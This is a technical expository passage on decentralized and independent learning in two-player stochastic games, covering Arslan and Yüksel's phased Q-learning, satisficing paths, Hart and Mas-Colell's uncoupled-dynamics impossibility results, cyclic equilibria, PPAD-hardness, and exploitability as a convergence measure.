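Learning at two speeds keeps the stage games nearly constant while the players adapt to each other. *Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Teams and Games* (Arslan and Yüksel, 2016) describes a method that goes further, keeping each player's whole policy constant for long stretches and requiring only partial information. The method reaches a Nash equilibrium in every identical-interest game and in many general-sum games, including the running example, but it finds only pure equilibria.

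### Phases

The method divides play into long phases. Each player has a marginal Q-table and a pure baseline policy. In every phase, each player does the following:

1. In each round, it takes its baseline action with probability 1 − ρ and otherwise picks an action at random.
2. It updates its marginal table by ordinary Q-learning, counting visits afresh in each phase to set the step size.
3. At the end of the phase, it lists the pure policies that choose, in every state, an action whose entry is within a tolerance δ of the largest.
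4. If its baseline policy is on the list, it keeps it. If not, it still keeps it with probability λ, called the inertia, and otherwise picks a new baseline policy from the list at random.

Suppose player 1's baseline action at the meeting is left, player 2's is right, and ρ = 0.05. Player 2 then chooses left 2.5 per cent of the time, so player 1's entries approach 0.025 × 4 = 0.1 for left and 0.975 × 2 = 1.95 for right. With a tolerance of 0.25, player 1's list contains only right, so player 1 switches to right with probability 1 − λ.

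During a phase, each player's behaviour is fixed, including the probabilities of its random actions, so the other player faces a Markov decision process. The theorem of Jaakkola, Jordan and Singh then applies to each player's Q-table as it does for a single learner.

Arslan and Yüksel also need one phase length that works whatever table a player starts with. They compare two tables that start from different values and receive the same samples. Each update pulls the gap between two corresponding entries towards at most γ times the largest gap, so all the gaps shrink to zero. Because there are finitely many pairs of pure policies, a long enough phase makes both players' tables accurate with probability as close to 1 as desired.

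### Tolerance, exploration and reachability

A table is never exact after a finite phase. Noise will make one of two equally good actions look slightly worse, and a player with no tolerance might then abandon an equilibrium for no reason. If the tolerance is too large, the player accepts policies that really are worse.

The limit on δ is the smallest nonzero difference between two of a player's correct entries in the same state, taken over both players and all pure policies of the opponent. In the running example this is 0.5, the amount player 1 gains by going instead of staying if player 2 goes and then chooses left. If δ = 0.25 and every entry is off by less than 0.125, entries that should tie differ by less than 0.25, and entries that should differ by 0.5 or more still differ by more than 0.25, so the list contains exactly the best replies. With δ = 0.6, the players could settle on both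 going and then both choosing right. Player 1 would then get 1 from the start, although staying would give it 1.5.

Exploration accounts for part of the permitted error, because the table is accurate for an opponent who sometimes acts at random, not for one who always follows the baseline policy. In the example, exploration shifts an entry by at most 2ρ, so ρ has to be below about 0.06 when δ = 0.25.

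The limits on δ and ρ depend on the rewards and transitions of the whole game, which players under partial information do not know, so they can only guess small values. Smaller values require longer phases.

The method also needs the weaker of the two reachability conditions for decentralised Q-learning, which is that some sequence of joint actions can lead from any state to any other. If the players rarely play such sequences, phases have to be very long. For example, if both players' baseline action at the start is to stay and ρ = 0.05, they both go on the same visit only about once in 1,600 visits. In a phase with 10,000 visits to the start, they would meet about six times and learn little about the meeting.

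### Weakly acyclic games

If the tables are accurate, the only thing left to analyse is how players switch policies between phases. A player makes a *strict best reply* when it switches to a policy that is optimal from every state against the other player's policy and better than its old one from at least one state. A game is *weakly acyclic* if every pair of pure policies can reach a pure equilibrium through a chain of strict best replies, made by one player at a time. The game may contain cycles of best replies, as long as some chain leads from each cycle to a pure equilibrium.

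Every identical-interest game in which the players share a discount factor is weakly acyclic. The players' values are the same, so a strict best reply by either one raises the value for both in at least one state and lowers it in none. A chain of strict best replies therefore never returns to an earlier pair of policies. There are finitely many pairs, so the chain must stop, and it can only stop at an equilibrium.

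The running example is also weakly acyclic, although the players disagree about where to meet. From any pair of policies, suppose player 2 moves first. Its best reply is to go and to match player 1's choice at the meeting. Player 1 then only has to decide whether to go, and that decision does not change player 2's best reply. Two moves are therefore always enough to reach an equilibrium.

Matching pennies and Shapley's game have no pure equilibrium, so they lie outside the class. In matching pennies the players still cycle through the four pairs of pure strategies. More generally, *Unsynchronized Decentralized Q-Learning* (Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel, 2023) describes how variants of the method, in an arbitrary game, lead play into a set of policies closed under best replies, where it may then cycle.

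### Why dissatisfied players sometimes stay

Suppose again that at the meeting player 1's baseline action is left and player 2's is right. Without inertia, both players would switch actions after every phase and never match. Players with exact marginal entries cycle in the same way.

With inertia, the players match after the next phase if exactly one of them switches, which happens with probability 2λ(1 − λ). For λ = 0.5 this is one half, so the chance that they are still mismatched after ten phases is less than 0.1 per cent. For λ = 0.99 they need about 50 phases on average to match. They end up on the right if player 1 switches and on the left if player 2 does.

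The general argument follows a chain of best replies in which, at each step, one player must move to a particular best reply while the other stays. The mover does so with probability (1 − λ) divided by the number of its best replies. The other player stays with probability at least λ, or with certainty if it is already playing a best reply. If no chain needs more than L steps, play reaches an equilibrium within L phases with probability at least some p > 0, wherever it begins. The probability of not having reached one after nL phases is therefore at most (1 − p)^n, which goes to zero as n grows. Neither player moves at an equilibrium, so play stays there.

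This argument does not guarantee convergence at a useful speed. In Medhin and colleagues' random test game, player 1 has 5^10 pure policies, or about 9.8 million, and player 2 has about 282 million. In a game that large, chains could be very long and p extremely small.

### What kind of convergence

In the real method a table is sometimes wrong, and a player may then leave an equilibrium. Let e be the probability that some table is inaccurate during a block of L phases. Arslan and Yüksel's recursion implies that, in the long run, the probability of being at an equilibrium after each block is at least

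(1 − e)p / (e + (1 − e)p).

With p = 0.5 and e = 0.01, this is 98 per cent. With p = 0.01 and the same e, it is only about 50 per cent, so the tables must be much more reliable in games where equilibria are hard to reach.

The theorem gives three guarantees for weakly acyclic games, depending on the phase lengths:

- If every phase is longer than some fixed length, the baseline policies form an equilibrium with probability at least 1 − ε in every sufficiently late phase. The required length depends on ε.
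- If the phase lengths grow without limit, that probability goes to 1.
- If they grow fast enough, then with probability 1 the baseline policies eventually stop changing, at a pure equilibrium.

Under the first two guarantees, the players may still leave equilibria infinitely often. The third rules this out, because the phases' probabilities of producing an inaccurate table then have a finite sum, and the Borel–Cantelli lemma implies that only finitely many phases produce one. Arslan and Yüksel prove that suitable phase lengths exist but do not calculate them.

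All three guarantees concern the baseline policies, but the players never stop taking random actions. With ρ = 0.05 and both baselines choosing left, player 1 averages about 3.8 at the meeting instead of 4.

Arslan and Yüksel tested the method on a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the state records whether both players cooperated in the previous round, but is wrong 30 per cent of the time. If the players are patient enough, this game has two pure equilibria, one in which both always defect and one in which both cooperate whenever the state indicates that they cooperated in the previous round. The players made 1,000 policy updates from each of the 16 pairs of pure policies, with ρ = 0.1 and λ = 0.5. Arslan and Yüksel paired each run with an idealised one in which players knew their best replies exactly.

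| Rounds per phase | Share of phases at an equilibrium | Share of phases with the same policies as the idealised run |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 13% |
| 25 | 53% | 34% |
| 100 | 93% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 69% |
| 50,000 | 99.8% | 97% |

Phases of 100 rounds were enough to keep the players at an equilibrium most of the time. The players needed far longer phases to match the idealised run, presumably because one early mistake can send play to the other equilibrium. These runs used a tolerance of zero, which the theorem does not allow, but this causes trouble only when a player has two equally good actions.

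### Phases that do not line up

Both players must end their phases at the same moment, which is hard to arrange when they may not know about each other. If player 2 switches policies in the middle of player 1's phase, player 1's Q-table mixes data from play against two different policies.

The shrinking step sizes make this worse. Suppose player 1 visits an entry 1,000 times in a phase, with step size 1/k on the kth visit, and player 2 switches policy after the first 900. The outdated rewards still make up 90 per cent of the entry. With a constant step size of 0.05, their weight after the last 100 visits is 0.95^100, or about 0.6 per cent. Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel therefore use constant step sizes in their unsynchronised version of the method. Each player chooses its own phase lengths, all between T and RT for some fixed R. Without an upper limit, one player could switch thousands of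 times during one phase of the other.

Inertia now also creates stretches in which both players happen to keep their policies long enough for the tables to adjust to them. Yongacoglu and colleagues prove that if the step sizes are small enough and T is large enough, the baseline policies form an equilibrium with probability at least 1 − ε in every sufficiently late round. The result again covers weakly acyclic games. It does not establish convergence with probability 1, because constant step sizes never average out the noise completely.

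### Reaching the best equilibrium

The method can stop at a poor equilibrium. In the earlier game, where each player gets 10 if they meet on the left and 1 if they meet on the right, it can stop at meeting on the right.

*Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games* (Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel, 2021) addresses this problem for common-interest games, in which both players strictly prefer certain joint policies to all others. Each player scores its policy at the end of every phase and uses the scores it remembers from recent phases to estimate the best result it can achieve. A player who falls short of that estimate explores other policies. The method reaches the best joint policies in a probabilistic sense.

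A variant in which each player has a preset aspiration level instead of a memory provably converges with probability 1 if that level separates the best joint policies from the rest. In the example, a level of 5 works. At 0.5 the players would accept meeting on the right, and at 11 they would never be satisfied. So the designer must already know roughly how good the best outcome is.

### Satisficing paths

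Arslan and Yüksel also widen the class of games by having each player compare its baseline policy with a randomly chosen alternative. The player may move to any better policy, even if it is not a best reply, which lets it escape some cycles of best replies. But this is not enough in the following one-round game from *Satisficing Paths to Equilibrium, Generalized Weakly Acyclic Games, and Learning* (Yongacoglu, Hickey and colleagues, 2024).

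| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 9, 9 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Middle** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 | 1, 2 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

The only pure equilibrium is (top, left). Starting from (middle, centre), player 2 improves by moving right, player 1 by moving to the bottom, player 2 by moving back to the centre, and player 1 by moving back to the middle. Neither player can gain by unilaterally leaving the four lower right cells, so no sequence of improving moves from there reaches the equilibrium, and the game is not weakly acyclic.

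The players can escape if a dissatisfied player may switch to any policy. At the middle row and centre column, player 1 is satisfied and player 2 is not. Player 2 can move to the left column, which lowers both payoffs to 0. Both players are then dissatisfied, so they are free to move to the top row and left column. A sequence of policies in which satisfied players stay put and dissatisfied players may switch to any policy is called a *satisficing path*, after the idea of ending a search once a result is good enough.

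Every two-player game with a strict pure equilibrium, where each player's policy is its only best reply to the other's, has such a path from every pure pair. If player 2 is dissatisfied, it moves to its equilibrium policy. Player 1 then has only one best reply, its own equilibrium policy, so it is either already there or dissatisfied, in which case it moves there while player 2 stays. The same argument applies with the roles exchanged. Yongacoglu and colleagues prove that a phased Q-learning method converges to an equilibrium in every stochastic game where such a path exists from every pure pair. Checking for a strict pure equilibrium is also easier than tracing chains of best replies from every pair of policies. The drawback is that players search at random, and a player may have millions of pure policies to try.

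The idea extends to mixed policies. Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel (2021), in *Satisficing Paths and Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games*, call a player satisfied if it could gain at most ε from any state by switching policies. They prove that for every ε > 0, every two-player stochastic game has a satisficing path from any pair of stationary policies to an approximate equilibrium, where both players are satisfied.

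The difficult case is when only one player, say player 1, is satisfied. If some policy for player 2 would leave both players dissatisfied, player 2 switches to it, and then both players switch to an equilibrium. In matching pennies, suppose both players always choose action 1, so that player 2 always loses. If player 2 instead chooses action 1 with probability 0.4, player 1 would do better with action 2, while player 2 would still do better by always choosing action 2. For small ε, both players are then dissatisfied, and both can switch to the equilibrium, in which each player chooses each action half the time.

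If player 2 has no such policy, it changes its policy gradually towards a best reply and stops as soon as it is satisfied. Player 1 is satisfied at every point before player 2 stops, and because values change continuously with the policies, player 1 is still satisfied when player 2 stops.

*Paths to Equilibrium in Games* (Yongacoglu, Pavel and colleagues, 2024) proves that paths to an exact equilibrium exist in one-round games with any number of players. The proof constructs such a path by making more and more players dissatisfied. The question is still open for stochastic games with three or more players.

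Even if a satisficing path exists, learners may not find it. Random search needs a finite set of policies, such as a grid of probabilities in steps of 0.01, and the grid must contain a satisficing path from every pair of policies to an approximate equilibrium. Yongacoglu and colleagues show that such paths exist in symmetric games, where both players have the same actions and swapping their actions swaps their rewards without affecting the next state. If only one player is dissatisfied, it copies the other's policy, and by symmetry both are then satisfied or both dissatisfied. If both are satisfied, they are at an approximate equilibrium. Otherwise, they can jump to one, provided that the grid is fine enough to contain it.

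Their learning method uses synchronised phases. Each player estimates the value of its current policy and the value of a best reply, and searches for a new policy only if the gap between the two is too large. For any chosen ψ > 0, if the phases are long enough, play is at an approximate equilibrium with probability at least 1 − ψ in every sufficiently late phase. Shapley's game is symmetric, so this guarantee covers it, although individual Q-learning fails there.

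The method was slow in a simulated game with two states, one a coordination game and the other a Prisoner's Dilemma. Across 250 runs with phases of 50,000 rounds, the share of runs at an approximate equilibrium rose from 6 per cent in the first phase to 36 per cent in the tenth and 91 per cent in the fiftieth, after 2.5 million rounds. The tolerance was also generous, since players were satisfied if they could gain no more than 2, which meant getting a little over 80 per cent of the best possible return in one state and over 85 per cent in the other.

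Regret testing, an earlier method by Foster and Young, already had a convergence guarantee for one-state games with two players, symmetric or not. Phased learning with mixed policies can therefore converge in matching pennies, though Arslan and Yüksel's version cannot. With several states and no symmetry, a path still exists from every pair of policies, but the proof takes limits over a continuous range of policies and does not show that any finite grid contains such a path. Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel therefore give no learning method for general two-player stochastic games.

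## What no theorem can promise for all general-sum games

None of the methods described so far provably reaches a Nash equilibrium in every two-player stochastic game. Several theorems limit what any such method could achieve, and they concern what the players know about each other, what a Q-table records, and how long it takes to compute an equilibrium. Each theorem has its own hypotheses, so a claim of general convergence contradicts the theorem only if the learning rule meets them.

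### Players who don't know each other's payoffs

Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, call a learning rule *uncoupled* if a player's policy updates may depend on both players' current policies and its own payoffs, but not on the other player's payoffs. Fictitious play is uncoupled, but Nash Q-learning is not, because each player uses the other's payoffs to keep a copy of the other's Q-table.

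Hart and Mas-Colell study one-state games with exactly one equilibrium each, so the players never have to choose between equilibria. Policies change continuously and without randomness, at rates that are smooth functions of the current policies. A successful rule must lead to the equilibrium from every starting point, and small deviations from the equilibrium must die out exponentially. A rule is uncoupled if the way each player's policy changes does not depend on the other player's payoff function. Hart and Mas-Colell prove that no uncoupled rule succeeds in every game of certain families, even if the games in a family differ only slightly. Players who know both payoff functions can succeed by computing the equilibrium x\* and moving straight towards it, with dx/dt = x\* − x.

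Matching pennies shows how the proof works. Let x1 and x2 be the probabilities with which players 1 and 2 choose action 1. At equilibrium, both are 1/2. If player 2 receives 0.92 instead of 1 when it wins with action 2, x1 must rise to 0.51 to keep player 2 indifferent. The equilibrium value of x2 stays at 1/2 because player 1's payoffs have not changed.

In the altered game, a successful rule must leave player 1 at rest when x1 = 0.51 and x2 = 1/2. Player 1's payoffs are the same in both games, so an uncoupled rule also leaves it at rest at this point in matching pennies. Other small changes to player 2's payoffs give the same result for every x1 near 1/2. Near the equilibrium, player 1's rate of change therefore depends only on player 2's deviation, and vice versa:

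dx1/dt ≈ c (x2 − 1/2) and dx2/dt ≈ d (x1 − 1/2),

for some constants c and d. Small deviations die out exponentially only if both eigenvalues of this linear system have negative real parts, but the eigenvalues add up to zero. If c and d have opposite signs, the policies circle the equilibrium, and if they have the same sign, some deviations grow.

The argument for two players and two actions does not exclude a slower approach to the equilibrium, but Hart and Mas-Colell's own examples do. One is a game by James Jordan in which each of three players wants to mismatch the next. Each player's equilibrium probability depends on a number in another player's payoffs, and in the words of *Stinespring's Dilation, Universal-NOT, and Limitations of Quantum Uncoupled Learning* (2026), "the equilibrium is controlled by the hidden parameter." There are now three eigenvalues, which again add up to zero.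 If none is zero, at least one has a positive real part, so some deviations grow. For example, *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (2026) notes that fictitious play ends up in a six-sided cycle in this game.

Hart and Mas-Colell's other example has two players, but each has infinitely many actions. Each player chooses a point in a disc, and near the centre each wants to be twice as far out as the other, in the same direction. The only equilibrium is for both to choose the centre, and every uncoupled rule that meets the other requirements is unstable there.

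The theorem is consistent with the convergence of individual Q-learning in zero-sum games. Smoothed players converge to a Nash distribution, which differs from the exact equilibrium once the payoffs of matching pennies are changed slightly. More generally, Hart and Mas-Colell point out that uncoupled rules can succeed in special classes of games, such as zero-sum games, where a player's own payoffs determine the other player's.

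The 2003 theorem also does not refute Theorem 3.1 of Medhin and colleagues. Their rule is uncoupled, but it falls outside the 2003 theorem because greedy players switch abruptly, the samples are random, and the tables contain more information than the current policies. The matching-pennies cycle refutes Theorem 3.1, while the 2003 theorem is a reason to doubt such a claim before reading its proof.

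### What memory and chance can add

Hart and Mas-Colell (2006), in *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium*, let players act at random and remember past rounds. Two or more players repeat a one-round game, see each other's actions and know only their own payoffs. The rule for choosing actions is stationary, meaning it does not depend on the number of rounds played.

If the players remember only the last round, no uncoupled rule finds a pure equilibrium in every game that has one. The following game is a counterexample.

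| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **B** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| **C** | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |

The only pure equilibrium is (C, C). A player whose last action was a best reply must repeat it, because the other player's payoffs might make the current pair the only pure equilibrium. In every cell except (C, C), exactly one player is making a best reply, so only the other can move. If one player chooses C, all three of the other's actions are equally good replies, so the other player repeats its last action. Play therefore never reaches (C, C) from another cell.

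Players can reach an equilibrium by remembering only the last two rounds. If both players have just repeated their actions and a player's own action is a best reply, that player repeats it again. Otherwise the player chooses at random. A repeated pair of actions therefore persists only if each is a best reply to the other, and random choice eventually leads the players to repeat an equilibrium.

Convergence is harder to guarantee for mixed equilibria. At an ε-equilibrium, neither player can gain more than ε by changing policy. Hart and Mas-Colell prove that, for small enough ε, no stationary uncoupled rule that uses only a fixed number of past rounds makes the players' actual probabilities of choosing each action converge, with probability 1, to an ε-equilibrium in every game.

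The proof compares two games in which player 1 has the same payoffs. Suppose the players remember only the last ten rounds. In the first game, matching pennies, runs of ten rounds in which both players choose action 1 will keep occurring by chance, and player 1 must still choose each action about half the time afterwards. In the second game, player 2 always does best with action 1, so after the same ten rounds player 1 must choose action 1 almost always. An uncoupled player 1 has the same information in both games, so it cannot do both.

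Players who can store information avoid this problem. In another construction by Hart and Mas-Colell, the players search at random until they have played the same block of actions twice in a row and both find its frequencies acceptable. They then record these frequencies and play them forever, whatever happens later. This requires only finite memory.

A Q-table with shrinking step sizes summarizes the whole past, so the impossibility result does not apply to it directly. Hart and Mas-Colell note that if rules could depend on time, players could use their first rounds to signal their payoffs through their actions, which would make the uncoupledness assumption almost meaningless.

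### Reaching equilibrium by random search

In the constructions above, players see each other's actions. The method in *Regret testing* (Foster and Young, 2006) does not need this information. Each player chooses a mixed policy from a grid and follows it for a phase of s rounds, except that in each round, with a small probability λ, it picks an action uniformly at random. At the end of the phase, the player compares the average payoff of each action in these random trials with its average payoff in the other rounds. If some action did better by more than a tolerance τ, the player draws a new policy at random from the grid, where every policy has a positive probability. Otherwise it keeps its policy.

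Foster and Young prove that in any two-player game with one state and finitely many actions, the players' behaviour is, with suitable parameters, an ε-equilibrium with probability at least 1 − ε in every sufficiently late round. If the players tighten the parameters slowly, play converges in probability to the set of equilibria.

The proof compares how often the players find an equilibrium with how often they leave one. If both players are dissatisfied, they may jump together to a near-equilibrium. If only one is dissatisfied, it may first jump to a policy that makes the other dissatisfied too. The chance of success within two phases has a lower bound that doesn't depend on the length of a phase. At a near-equilibrium, a player leaves only if its payoff estimates are badly wrong, and this probability falls exponentially as phases get longer. With long enough phases, the players therefore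 spend nearly all their time near an equilibrium. (The argument changes slightly if one player has an action that is always a best reply.)

This is consistent with the impossibility results because a player's current policy depends on random draws outside the observed history, and without tightening parameters the players never settle permanently.

Germano and Lugosi (2007), in *Global Nash convergence of Foster and Young's regret testing*, strengthen the result. Their players also redraw their policies occasionally even when satisfied, and their phases get longer over time. In almost every finite one-state game with any number of players, the policies converge with probability 1 to a single Nash equilibrium. A variant reaches an ε-equilibrium in every finite one-state game. Players need to observe only their own payoffs, but they must use the same parameters and start their phases together.

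Foster and Young's bounds show how slow this can be. For two actions each, payoffs between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.1, the bounds require:

- a tolerance τ of at most 0.1²/48 ≈ 0.0002
- a random action at most once in about 77,000 rounds
- a grid of about 54,000 policies per player
- phases of about 6.6 × 10^17 rounds

At a billion rounds per second, one phase would take about 21 years. These values are sufficient but not necessary, so shorter phases may work in a particular game. But the search also slows as the number of actions grows, and Germano and Lugosi conclude from their proof that the time to reach an ε-equilibrium increases at least exponentially with that number.

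The search space is very large when a game has several states. In Medhin and colleagues' random test game, even a coarse grid with probabilities in steps of 0.1 has 1,001 mixed choices for player 1 and 8,008 for player 2 in each state. Over ten states, that makes about 10^69 pairs of stationary policies.

### Tables that don't determine a policy

Nash Q-learning is coupled, so the results about uncoupled rules do not limit it. But its players derive their policies from Q-tables, and Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman (2005) show in *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games* that even the correct tables may not contain enough information to determine those policies.

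Their example has two states and γ = 3/4. Only player 1 acts in state 1, and only player 2 acts in state 2. The acting player either keeps the game in the current state or moves it to the other. The rewards are as follows, with player 1's first.

| | Keep | Send |
|---|---|---|
| **State 1 (player 1 acts)** | 1, 0 | 0, 3 |
| **State 2 (player 2 acts)** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

No pair of pure policies is an equilibrium, because player 2 prefers to match player 1's action and player 1 prefers to do the opposite of player 2's. In the only stationary equilibrium, player 1 sends with probability 2/3 and player 2 sends with probability 5/12.

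We can derive the equilibrium Q-values because each acting player is indifferent between its actions. If keeping is as good as sending for player 1, state 1 is worth 1/(1 − 3/4) = 4 to player 1. Sending must then also yield 4, so state 2 is worth 16/3 to player 1 (3/4 × 16/3 = 4). The joint tables are below.

| | Keep | Send |
|---|---|---|
| **State 1** | 4, 4 | 4, 6 |
| **State 2** | 7, 4 | 3, 4 |

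In each state, the acting player's two entries are equal, so every policy is a best reply in the stage games. State 2 is worth 7 × 7/12 + 3 × 5/12 = 16/3 to player 1 only if player 2 plays the action worth 3 to player 1 with probability 5/12, and the tables don't determine that probability.

A second game is the same except that player 1 gets 0.25 more for sending in state 1 and 0.25 more when player 2 keeps in state 2. For sending to be worth the same 4 as keeping, state 2 must now be worth 5 to player 1, since 0.25 + 3/4 × 5 = 4. Player 2 must therefore send with probability 1/2. All eight Q-values are the same as in the first game. If player 2 still sent with the first game's probability of 5/12, player 1 could get about 4.76 from state 1 by always sending, more than the 4 it gets by keeping. Zinkevich and colleagues prove that for every game of this kind there is another with the same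 Q-values but a different equilibrium.

Zinkevich and colleagues note that storing state values as well as Q-values might solve the problem. In the example, the state values 16/3 and 5 identify the two probabilities. Players with marginal tables face a related problem. Player 2's payoffs and marginal table are the same in both games, so player 2 cannot determine from them whether to send with probability 5/12 or 1/2. The games differ in player 1's payoffs, as in Hart and Mas-Colell's argument.

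### Backups that cycle

In the same game, repeated backups do not even find the equilibrium values. Each backup computes the joint tables from the current state values, picks an equilibrium of each stage game and takes its payoffs as the new state values. In this game, a stage game is in equilibrium when the acting player chooses its larger entry. With state values starting at zero, the acting players' entries are as follows.

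| Backup | Player 1: keep, send | Choice | Player 2: keep, send | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00, 0.00 | Keep | 1.00, 0.00 | Keep |
| 2 | 1.75, 2.25 | Send | 1.75, 0.00 | Keep |
| 3 | 2.69, 3.94 | Send | 2.31, 2.81 | Send |
| 4 | 3.95, 1.27 | Keep | 3.11, 3.23 | Send |
| 5 | 3.96, 2.21 | Keep | 3.43, 2.43 | Keep |
| 6 | 3.97, 3.91 | Keep | 3.57, 1.82 | Keep |
| 7 | 3.98, 5.18 | Send | 3.68, 1.36 | Keep |

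The choices in backup 7 are the same as in backup 2, and the cycle of five backups repeats forever. The values jump for the same reason as in the Up and Down example. Zinkevich and colleagues prove that from this start no rule for selecting Nash or correlated equilibria makes the values converge to those of the stationary equilibrium. The game violates Hu and Wellman's conditions because the equilibrium in its correct stage games is neither a global optimum nor a saddle point. Friend-or-foe values converge here, but the resulting policies are not an equilibrium.

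These results concern exact backups. Nash Q-learning with small step sizes changes its tables gradually and might still approach the correct ones, but even then the players could not determine the equilibrium policies from those tables.

A cycle of backups can still be useful because it can produce a *cyclic equilibrium*, which Zinkevich and colleagues define as a fixed rotation of stationary policies from which no player gains by deviating at any point. Backups work from later rounds to earlier ones, so the players go through the five pairs of policies in the reverse of the order in which the backups produced them. The players also need a common clock so that they switch policies together.

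In tests on 1,000 random turn-taking games of each size, backups reached a stationary policy or a cycle of at most 100 steps in 99.99 per cent of cases. Other tests used random games in which both players act at the same time. In 26 per cent of those with ten states and three actions each, none of eight selection rules reached a stationary equilibrium. One of those rules, which picks the correlated equilibrium with the largest total payoff, found a cyclic equilibrium about 99 per cent of the time.

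### How hard equilibria are to compute

Computing a Nash equilibrium is also PPAD-hard, however much the players know, even with two players and one state. PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution, but no known general method finds one in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is PPAD-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every problem in the class.

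With several states, even approximate equilibria are hard to compute. *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang, 2022) proves that, for some constant ε that does not shrink as the game grows, finding a stationary ε-equilibrium is PPAD-hard with two players and γ = 1/2, even if only one player acts in each state. The paper's definition of ε-equilibrium matches the one used here, in which no player can gain more than ε by changing strategy, whatever the starting state. If the limit applies only to the average gain over starting states, hardness for a constant ε depends on an unproved conjecture called "PCP for PPAD".

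The proof constructs a game that encodes a circuit. Each node of the circuit becomes a state, and the probability of one action there represents the node's value. Rewards and transitions force the players' choices to satisfy each gate's constraint, so any approximate equilibrium gives a consistent set of values for the circuit. Finding such values is known to be PPAD-hard.

*The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) shows that the problem remains hard when one player, the controller, determines all transitions and each player has only two actions. The game used has γ = 1/16 and values scaled between 0 and 1. At each circuit state, the other player receives 1 for matching the controller's action, and the controller receives 1 if the other player chooses action 1. The state represents 1 if the other player chooses action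 1 at least three quarters of the time, and 0 if that player chooses it at most a quarter of the time.

The controller's own action does not affect its immediate reward, so it chooses the action whose next state is worth more to it. A state represents the opposite bit from another state if action 0 leads to that other state and action 1 leads to a permanent state worth 1/2. If the other state represents 0, it is worth at most 19/64 ≈ 0.30 to the controller, who therefore chooses action 1. If it represents 1, it is worth at least 45/64 ≈ 0.70, and the controller chooses action 0. In both cases the other player copies the choice. Two more kinds of gate complete the circuit.

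Farina and colleagues also credit Deng and co-authors with proving in 2023 that the problem of finding an approximate stationary equilibrium is in PPAD, so it is no harder than the hardest problems in that class.

These results restrict how quickly learning can reach equilibrium, but they don't rule out convergence in the limit. If two learners with an update rule that is fast to compute always reached an ε-equilibrium within polynomially many rounds, simulating them would solve every problem in PPAD quickly. Unless PPAD problems can be solved that quickly, any such rule must be slow in some games, whether its players have full or partial information. Regret testing is consistent with this, because it may take extremely long. Each round of Nash Q-learning requires computing an equilibrium of a general stage game, which is itself PPAD-hard.

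*On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (2026) defines two families of learning dynamics and proves that, unless complexity classes collapse, no rule in these families that has certain properties and easily computed steps converges to a Nash equilibrium in every game. The result needs some such restrictions, because a rule that goes directly to a precomputed equilibrium always converges.

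### Easier targets

Uncoupled learners can reach correlated equilibria in one-state games without a mediator. In Hart and Mas-Colell's regret matching, a player usually repeats its last action. It switches to another action with probability proportional to how much more it would have earned by playing that action in every past round where it played its current one. If all players do this, the long-run frequencies of joint actions approach the set of correlated equilibria, although the players may keep changing actions. Germano and Lugosi note that uncoupled players can reach an approximate correlated equilibrium in a number of rounds that grows logarithmically with the number of actions.

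The shared history replaces the shared signal. At the meeting, for example, the players could end up both choosing left in half the rounds and both choosing right in the other half, as they would with the coin toss described earlier.

A *coarse correlated equilibrium* is a weaker target than a Nash equilibrium. The players' actions may depend on a shared signal, and neither player gains by deciding in advance to ignore it and follow its own policy. A linear program finds one quickly in a one-state game, but with several states, stationary coarse correlated equilibria are as hard to find as stationary Nash equilibria in the constructions above. In Daskalakis and colleagues' game, only one player acts at a time, so the players have no simultaneous actions to correlate. Farina and colleagues' proof covers policies that do correlate the players' actions.

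The problem becomes easy if policies may depend on the round number. With γ = 0.9, rewards after round 46 make up less than 1 per cent of the largest possible total, so the players can ignore them. Solving a linear program for each state in round 46 gives the values needed to solve round 45, and so on back to round 1. Each value is computed once from values already fixed, so the calculation cannot cycle and needs no contraction.

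Players can also learn such a policy without knowing the game. In a method by Daskalakis and colleagues, each player runs a separate learning rule for every state and round, starting with the last round and working backwards. It needs only its own actions and rewards, the states, and random numbers shared with the other player. The number of plays needed is at most about

S³A / ((1 − γ)^10 ε³),

ignoring constants and logarithms, where S is the number of states and A the larger of the two players' numbers of actions. This is polynomial, but for the random test game with γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1 it is about 7 × 10^16.

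The bound depends on the larger of the two players' action counts, 7, rather than on the 35 joint actions. Garrido-Merchán notes that an earlier method, V-learning, has the same advantage, but its policies depend on the history of play as well as the state and round.

Farina and colleagues explain that if only one player controls the transitions, both players can learn efficiently by minimising regret, and their average play is a coarse correlated equilibrium over whole stationary policies. To play this equilibrium, the players draw a shared random number once, before the first round, and use it to select a pair of pure stationary policies that they follow throughout. In the same games, finding an equilibrium in which they draw a new signal in every round, with probabilities that depend only on the current state, is PPAD-hard.

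## Testing convergence in simulation

No theorem covers learning in every general-sum game, so researchers often support convergence claims with simulations. A single run that cycles forever, as in matching pennies, refutes a general claim of convergence. Runs that converge are weaker evidence because learning may behave differently in other kinds of games, and their value depends on what the researchers measured.

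### Exploitability

The most direct measure is exploitability, the most that either player could gain by switching to a best response while the other player's policy stays fixed. Let vi(s) be player i's value in state s under the current policies, and bi(s) the highest value that player i could get from s against the other player's current policy. Then

exploitability = the largest bi(s) − vi(s) over both players and all states.

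It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the policies are a Nash equilibrium.

The experimenter knows the rewards and transition probabilities, even if the players do not, so they can compute both terms. The current values come from solving a system of linear equations, one per state. For b1, the experimenter averages the rewards and transitions over player 2's policy and solves the resulting single-player problem by repeating the Bellman operation. In a game with rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, no value exceeds 10, so 100 repetitions from a table of zeros leave an error of at most 10 × 0.9^100 ≈ 0.0003.

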